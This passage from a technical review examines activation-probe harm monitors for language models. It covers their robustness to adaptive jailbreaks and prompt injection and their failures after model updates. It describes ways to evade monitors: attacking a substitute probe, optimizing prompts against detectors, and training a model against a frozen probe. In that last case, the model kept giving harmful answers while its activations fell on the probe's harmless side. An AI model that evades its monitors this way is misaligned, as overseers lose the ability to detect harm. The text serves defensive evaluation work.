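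| HyPE | Monitor | Prompts missed, including some no longer harmful | 1% | up to 88% |
| Activation consistency training, five models | Changes behaviour | Harmful requests answered | 0% to 11% | 0% to 33% |
| Activation steering | Changes behaviour | Average harmfulness score, out of 100 | 7.10 | 12.55 and 15.54 |

The rows measure different things, so they can't rank the defences.

### Attacking a substitute for the monitor

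In the adaptive test of the ordinary probe, the attacker trained a second probe and looked for prompts that got past it. The deployed probe missed 93% of the resulting harmful responses, although the attacker had never queried it. Keeping an ordinary probe private therefore gives little protection when attackers can train a similar one, because the two tend to learn similar directions.

An attacker can also build a substitute for the watermark detector, but it will have a different secret direction. Aremu and colleagues kept only prompts that evaded one detector, so all of them evaded that detector. They evaded another detector with a different secret direction 37% of the time on average, and between 24% and 59% for individual pairs. The protection therefore depends on keeping the direction secret, and Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the deployed detector.

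Adaptation probably didn't weaken the attack, even though the miss rate fell from 68% to 37%. Learning about the wrong secret direction shouldn't help an attacker, but there is no obvious reason it would hurt. Miss rates also fell slightly in the adaptive test for two monitors that classify the response text, from 90% to 85% and from 88% to 79%, so the adaptive prompts may have been easier to detect for some other reason. The gap between the ordinary probe's 93% and the watermark's 37% is better evidence that the secret direction helps, though the attacker produced separate prompts for each monitor.

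Aremu and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, selecting prompts that evaded four detectors with different secret directions and testing them on a fifth. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates produced a harmful response and evaded all four. Six of those 16 also evaded the fifth, which is 37.5% of the selected prompts or 0.6% of all candidates. An operator needs both percentages, since the first estimates how likely a selected prompt is to evade a new detector and the second gives an idea of how much work it takes to find one that does. With only 16 selected prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 18% to 61%.

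### Misses that may no longer be harmful

Maljkovic and colleagues tested several detectors adaptively, querying each one to select paraphrases that evaded it. They report that HyPE kept detecting well across their attacks, while existing defences often failed.

HyPE did much worse in another test, where the attacker had full access to the encoder and knew HyPE's exact boundary between harmless and harmful prompts. The attacker looked for prompts that the encoder would place close to a known harmful prompt, and could give more or less weight to evading HyPE. HyPE caught 99% of the prompts when the attacker gave no weight to evasion. As the weight increased, detection fell to 80%, then 35%, then 12%.

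Maljkovic and colleagues argue that evading HyPE required giving up the harmful intent, citing examples of the altered prompts and the resulting images. If they are right, the 88% in the table greatly overstates the danger. But the examples don't show how often the intent disappeared. Even if only a tenth of the 65% of prompts that HyPE missed at its 35% detection setting were still harmful, 6.5% of all the prompts would be useful to an attacker, compared with at most 1% when the attacker ignored HyPE. To judge the result, a reader needs the share of missed prompts that still produced harmful images at each setting.

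### Training a model to treat rewrites alike

Activation consistency training held up well against adaptive jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues trained five models on about 100 pairs of requests each, along with 100 harmless prompts to preserve normal behaviour, and then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. As a control, they also trained attackers against the undefended models, and these succeeded on 88% to 100% of harmful requests. A weak attack method therefore can't be the only reason for the low success rates against some defended models.

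They also tried the method against prompt injection. This time they trained each model to respond to text with planted instructions the same way it had responded to the clean version. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after each kind of training.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive jailbreaks | Fixed injections | Adaptive injections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 59.3% |
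| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4% | 14% | 0.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.2% | 33% | 2.0% | 96% or more |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0% | 0% | 34.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% | 1% | 39.3% | 37.0% |

In the adaptive jailbreak test, the attacker had 40 attempts per request and needed only one to succeed. If each fixed jailbreak was a single attempt, the extra attempts alone could explain why Gemma's figure rose from 11.2% to 33%. If each attempt had an independent 11.2% chance of success, at least one of the 40 would succeed on about 99% of requests.

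Extra attempts can't explain the prompt injection results in the same way. The attacker had eight attempts. If each had an independent 0.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 5.5% of the time, far below the 59.3% for Qwen3-8B. The attacker must have found injections that worked much better than the fixed ones.

In the two adaptive tests, each jailbreak attacker trained on about 1,800 attempts and each injection attacker on about 19,200. The jailbreak attacker was a larger model, and the tasks differ, so the shorter search may not explain why the defence did better against jailbreaks. Still, the zeros in the table come from a fairly short search, and Shah and colleagues did not test attackers with access to the model's weights.

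The fixed tests sometimes favoured the defence that did worse against an adaptive attack. Shah and colleagues compared their method, which trains the model's activations, with one that uses the same pairs to train its answers. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed injections succeeded 27.6% of the time against the answer-trained model and 39.3% against the activation-trained one. Under the adaptive attack, the rates were 57.4% and 37.0%, respectively.

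### Steering with more and less access

Chen and colleagues ran their adaptive tests on Mistral 7B. They automatically scored how harmful and specific each answer was, so their results are average scores, not the share of attacks that succeeded. On prompts that nobody had optimized against the steering, the undefended model scored 63.34 and the steered model scored 7.10.

Optimizing prompts against the steered model raised the score to 12.55. The score reached 15.54 when the search also used the defence's internal values to find prompts that the steering would struggle to correct. Compared with this stronger attack, the non-adaptive test had understated the risk by more than half. Adaptation weakened the defence, but steering still kept the score to about a quarter of the undefended model's.

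The rise from 12.55 to 15.54 shows why a report has to state what the tester could see. These figures cover only one model and one type of search, and an attacker with a better search might do more damage. The protection also made the model refuse more harmless but borderline questions, up from 1.7% to 20.7%.

### Whether the protection carries over

In a few cases, training on rewrites has protected against attackers who adapted to the defence. Consistency training kept the success rate of adaptive jailbreaks at or near zero on three of five models. Training on rewrites also made adaptive attacks less successful against the text detector that Liu and colleagues studied. A defence trained to respond the same way to many wordings plausibly learns something about the request itself, so a new wording has less effect.

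Protection depends on which attacks the training covers. Chen and colleagues trained an earlier steering method, AlphaSteer, on one family of jailbreaks and tested it on six. Its harmfulness score was 8.78 on the family it was trained on but averaged 32.29 on the other five. Training on three families gave an average of 29.58 on the remaining three. This was better than no defence, but protection was much weaker on unfamiliar attacks, even though nobody had optimized them against AlphaSteer.

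A good score on fixed rewrites also doesn't show whether the protection will carry over to adaptive attacks. After consistency training, fixed jailbreaks and fixed injections almost never succeeded against Qwen3-8B. Adaptive jailbreaks still failed, but adaptive injections succeeded on most of the test examples. The fixed scores alone gave no reason to expect this difference.

The case for carry-over is weaker for activation monitors because the successes involve a model's behaviour or a detector that reads text. Consistency training makes activations more alike at the tokens just before the reply, where some probes read them. This might make those probes harder to evade, but Shah and colleagues measured only the model's answers. The ordinary probe is the monitor in these studies most like those that operators use, and it missed more harmful responses when the attacker had practised on a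 substitute.

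## When the model changes instead of the text

Rewrite tests keep the model fixed, so they don't show whether a monitor still works after fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples. After fine-tuning, the same request produces different activations, but the probe's weights and threshold are still fitted to the old ones. A monitor could catch every rewrite of a request on one version of a model and miss the original wording on the next version.

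The toy model from the first section shows two ways this can happen. It has w = (2, −1), b = −1 and a threshold of 2.5. A harmful request with h = (3, 1) scores 4, and a harmless one with h = (1, 3) scores −2. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the first number in every activation by 1. The scores drop to 2 and −4, so the harmful request still ranks higher, but the monitor misses it. Lowering the threshold would fix this. Now suppose fine-tuning swaps the two numbers in every activation. The harmful request scores −2 and the harmless one scores 4, so any threshold that flags the harmful request also flags the harmless one. A new probe with w = (−1, 2) would work as well as the old one did.

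The expected damage to the monitor depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a skill or a manner of answering and isn't meant to affect the monitor. Other fine-tuning teaches a model to understand disguised text, so that anyone reading the requests can't tell what the user wants. Developers or attackers can also train a model against the probe itself by rewarding it for low probe scores. This counts as optimized obfuscation if the scores fall while the harmful behaviour remains.

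### From base model to chat model

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested whether probes still work after large but ordinary changes to the model. The study covers 12 small models, three from each of four families: a base model, which has only learned to continue text; an instruction-tuned version, trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones; and a copy of the instruction-tuned version with its weights edited to remove refusal.

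For each model, Llorente-Saguer used the difference between the average activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests as the probe's direction w. As in Schwarz's probes, each number was the largest value across the request's tokens. Llorente-Saguer then applied the base model's direction to the two related models. The table compares this direction with the one fitted on the instruction-tuned model.

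| Family | Angle between the two directions | TPR at 1% FPR, own direction | TPR at 1% FPR, base model's direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 82.1% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 75.1% | 17.5% |

The old direction worked nearly as well as the new one in three families and failed in Gemma-3. The angle between the two directions partly explains this difference. The gap between the new model's average harmful and average harmless activations, when measured along the old direction, is multiplied by the cosine of that angle. It keeps 95% of its size at 18° and 78% at 39°, but only 29% at 73°.

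Harmful requests were still easy to separate from harmless ones in Gemma-3, since a refitted direction caught 75.1% of them. The problem showed up only mildly in AUROC, which was 0.922 with the old direction and 0.979 with the refitted one.

Removing refusal did much less damage. Directions fitted on instruction-tuned models lost at most 0.003 AUROC on the refusal-removed versions. This is evidence against the worry that a probe may only detect that the model is about to refuse, because these probes kept working on models that no longer refused.

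The transfer tests between model versions used only probes that read the whole request, so their results may not apply to probes that read the end of the chat template, just before the reply. Llorente-Saguer found a very different direction at that position. Deleting that direction and refitting the probes cut AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 for probes at that position, but changed AUROC by at most 0.02 for probes that read the whole request.

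The 12 models have at most 1.3 billion parameters, and all requests were single messages in clean English. Further tests on Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters gave similar results, although one model lost as much as 9.4 percentage points of detection at 1% FPR.

### A threshold can fail while the ranking holds

Llorente-Saguer calculated each detection rate at the threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the model being tested. An operator who updates a model but not its monitor keeps the old threshold. To test this case, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the probes, and applied them to the next public version of each model. They studied 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons.

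False alarms rose most when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. The share of harmless prompts that the monitor flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. An update from one instruction-tuned Mistral to the next instead cut detection of harmful prompts from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.973.

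A small shift in scores is enough to do this. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean flags 1% of them. When an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags about 9%. The ranking is unchanged because harmful scores rise by the same amount. Shire and Kim tested a version of this explanation in which an update can also change the spread of the harmless scores. It matched the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases. The calculation used scores from after the update, so it explains the changes but couldn't have forecast them.

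False alarms at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in one group, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. In the other group, which mostly covers changes to models already trained as assistants, they doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differ in how the prompts were formatted and which tokens the probe read, so Shire and Kim are right not to conclude that later updates are safer.

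The subject of the fine-tuning also seems to matter, and training a model to be safer may disturb its harm monitor more than ordinary training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on ordinary instructions and on data meant to make models safer. After 25 steps, false alarms at the worst-affected layer were 1.6 times the target with the ordinary data and 21 times the target with one of the safety datasets.

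Resetting the threshold fixes the false alarms. Shire and Kim passed 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores. In the nine comparisons where they report this, false alarms returned to within 2% of the target rate. The new threshold also showed that the old one had inflated the detection rate on the updated Mistral. With the old threshold, the frozen monitor appeared to catch 79.1% of harmful prompts, up from 39.6% before the update, but it caught only 35.1% once the new threshold brought false alarms back to 1%.

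### When the ranking falls too

A new threshold can't help when a probe no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that this failure is common after fine-tuning. Duan froze probes for four properties, including harmfulness, on two models and then updated the models in 12 ways. Some updates only stored the weights at lower precision to save memory. Others fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights.

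Lowering the model's numerical precision rarely hurt the probes. Depending on the method, 0.8% to 3.3% of probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 43% to 54% after the various kinds of LoRA fine-tuning. For harmfulness probes, the median drop in detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 10 percentage points across all the updates.

These losses are far larger than those in Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons, where AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The choice of layer may be part of the reason. Shire and Kim's figure is for the layer that had worked best before the update, and they saw AUROC drop by up to 0.106 at other layers. Duan's figures combine six fixed layers. Duan's probes also read a single token, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many. The studies also used different updates, so comparing them can't show how much each choice matters.

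In most of Duan's cases, the information had moved and could be found again. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, by a lenient standard that counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or reached a final AUROC above 0.70.

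*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar result during continued training. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, and a map of this kind restored all nine probes it was tried on. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the activations had also changed shape.

Mapping the activations back doesn't necessarily make the old threshold valid again. Shire and Kim tried two such maps. AUROC held up, but with one of the maps the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case they tested. An operator who repairs a monitor this way still has to set the threshold again.

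### Moving a monitor to a different model

Sometimes an operator replaces a model with an unrelated one. Models trained separately need not represent the same thing with the same numbers, and their activations may differ in number of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions.

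Their alternative describes each input by its relation to a fixed list of examples, called anchors. Both models process the same anchors. For each new input with activation u, and each anchor with activation v, the method computes the angle

arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|)).

With 600 anchors, every input becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. The method joins the activations from all layers, so nobody has to match layers between models. A probe trained on one model's angles can then run on another's without labels from the second model. In the toy model, swapping the two numbers in every activation would ruin an ordinary probe but leave every angle unchanged. The method doesn't cancel every change, because shifting all activations by the same amount would still alter the angles.

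The safety test measured how well a probe could detect that a model's own answer was unsafe, using labels from Llama Guard. On prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe exchanges, anchored probes had an AUROC of 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 after transfer to another model. On a set of real user conversations, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. Averaged over the two datasets, the transferred probes kept 85% of the original probes' advantage over guessing.

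The method mostly did worse on model families outside the six models used to develop it. AUROC on the two datasets was 0.792 and 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.630 and 0.726 for Gemma-3-12B, and 0.575 and 0.669 for GPT-OSS-20B. The BeaverTails figures are imprecise because these newer models gave very few unsafe answers.

A probe can fail to transfer even when the new model contains the information the probe was trained to detect. In a separate test, Bakker and Louizos used probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. Transferred probes scored about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.79.

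Anchored probes also held up better than standard ones when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals. The method looks promising for operators who update their models often or have few labeled examples. But most of these results are AUROC figures. The transferred probes lost more when Bakker and Louizos measured detection at a 10% false alarm rate, which is higher than most operators would accept.

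### Teaching a model to read disguised text

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to understand encoded requests that are unintelligible to people and text filters. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* tested whether activation probes could still detect harmful requests encoded this way. It trained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B before this fine-tuning and never retrained them.

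Before the model learned the encodings, the probes did little better than chance on encoded requests, with an AUROC of about 0.60. The model couldn't decode the text, so its activations contained little information about the request. After fine-tuning, the model could recover the meaning, and the old probes could detect harmful requests from its activations. Their AUROC rose to 0.9885, close to the 0.999 on plain text.

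This is an advantage over filters that only see the text. But the fine-tuning rewarded the model for understanding encoded requests, not for low probe scores, so the result is not evidence about training aimed at the probe. Understanding a request tends to produce the activations that the probe detects, so the training probably helped the monitor. Training against the probe would have the opposite effect. The study acknowledges that it did not test opponents who optimize against its probes.

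The result is also slightly hard to reconcile with the failures after ordinary fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that learning an encoding mainly changes how the model first processes the unfamiliar text, and doesn't change how it later handles the meaning. The study doesn't test this. Even with a high AUROC, the original threshold may no longer be right.

### Training against the probe

Developers have a legitimate reason to train against a probe, because training on a model's answers can teach it just to look well behaved, while training on its activations might also change the processing behind those answers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tried this, using probes as the only signal for what to change.

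For harmfulness, the study started from two models that usually comply with harmful requests: a Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and an early Mistral 7B. It trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. These probes score the model's answer, so they do a slightly different job from monitors that read the request. At each step the model wrote answers, the probes scored every token, and the training adjusted the model to reduce

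max(0, 1 + z)

averaged over the tokens, where z is the probe's score and a positive score means harmful. This penalty is zero once every token scores −1 or less. A second penalty discouraged changes to the model's behaviour on harmless tasks.

A model can reduce the probe penalty to zero either by giving harmless answers or by giving harmful answers whose activations fall on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. When the study kept the probes frozen, the model did the latter. The penalty went to zero, but the answers still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 16 nonlinear probes instead of one linear probe didn't prevent this.

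In the other version, after each change to the model, the researchers ran the labeled answers through it again and trained the probes a little further. Moving activations across an old boundary then stopped working, because the extra training soon moved the boundary too. Harmful compliance fell substantially, and the models kept most of their general ability.

After this training, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. More often, they answered a different, harmless question. One, for example, treated a question about a weapon as a question about cooking. Some answers had no content and others were garbled, especially from Mistral. The probes had only penalized harmful answers, and the training did not specify what a good answer was.

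Honesty training went more smoothly. On a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Its answers stayed coherent.

The study then fitted new linear probes to the models that had been trained against continuously updated probes. For harmfulness, the new probes' AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes could evidently still detect both properties after this training. The study also reports that new probes could detect harmfulness in models trained against frozen probes, even though the frozen probes had become useless.

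Earlier work, as the study describes it, found that training on signals of this kind can produce evasion instead of better behaviour, depending on the detector and the training method. Some people argue that developers should never do it, because models may learn to evade the tools used to check them. The new results weaken that absolute position, but they cover two properties and three models of modest size, and the fresh harmfulness probes were tested on answers from the same source as their training data. Even an AUROC near 0.9 can go with poor detection at a strict threshold, as it did for Gemma-3, which had an AUROC of 0.922 but detection of only 17.5%.

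The version with a frozen probe is the relevant one for an operator who already has a monitor in place, because someone fine-tuning a model to escape that monitor has no reason to keep improving the probe between steps. Passing a rewrite test gives no protection against this fine-tuning, since it can change how the model represents every wording at once.

### What to check after an update

After any change to the weights, the tester should rerun the frozen monitor at its old threshold on stored harmful and harmless requests, including the rewrites from the original test. Reusing those rewrites takes little work because they are already written and checked. Comparing AUROC before and after the update isn't enough. Shire and Kim tested which checks would have detected a doubling or halving of false alarms across 156 combinations of update and layer. A rule based on large drops in AUROC caught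 1.9% of these failures. Counting how many stored harmless prompts the monitor flagged before and after the update caught 93.6%, though it also raised an alarm in 11.4% of the combinations where little had changed.

If only the false alarm rate has changed, the tester can set a new threshold and count the misses again. The harmless prompts used to set it should come from the same kind of traffic as the original ones. Shire and Kim cite other work in which a new threshold restored the target rate only under that condition.

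The tester should also fit a fresh probe to the updated model, using the original training requests and the same method, and compare it with the frozen probe on held-out requests. If the frozen probe catches 20% of harmful requests at 1% FPR and the fresh one catches 75%, roughly as happened with Gemma-3, the signal has moved. The operator can then switch to the fresh probe once it has passed the same tests as the old one. The comparison is worth making even when the frozen probe seems to work well, because a fresh one may do better.

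Refitting a probe can also recover only part of the loss. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probes for a different property while a model was trained on coding with reinforcement learning. The frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. According to the paper, the gap between the two probes doesn't neatly separate information that moved from information that disappeared.

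The signal may still be present when a fresh probe fails. The tester may have picked the wrong layer or readout position, used too few examples, or needed a different kind of probe. In the Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer's linear directions had an AUROC below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20, while a method that scored the angle of the activation stayed above 0.95 in the same layers. Someone who had tried only the linear directions could easily have concluded that those layers contained little information about harm.

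The tester can also check the model's answers. If the model still answers a harmful request correctly and in detail, information about what the request asks for must be somewhere in its activations. The tester should then try other layers, other tokens and a more flexible probe, and the operator should rely on a different filter in the meantime.
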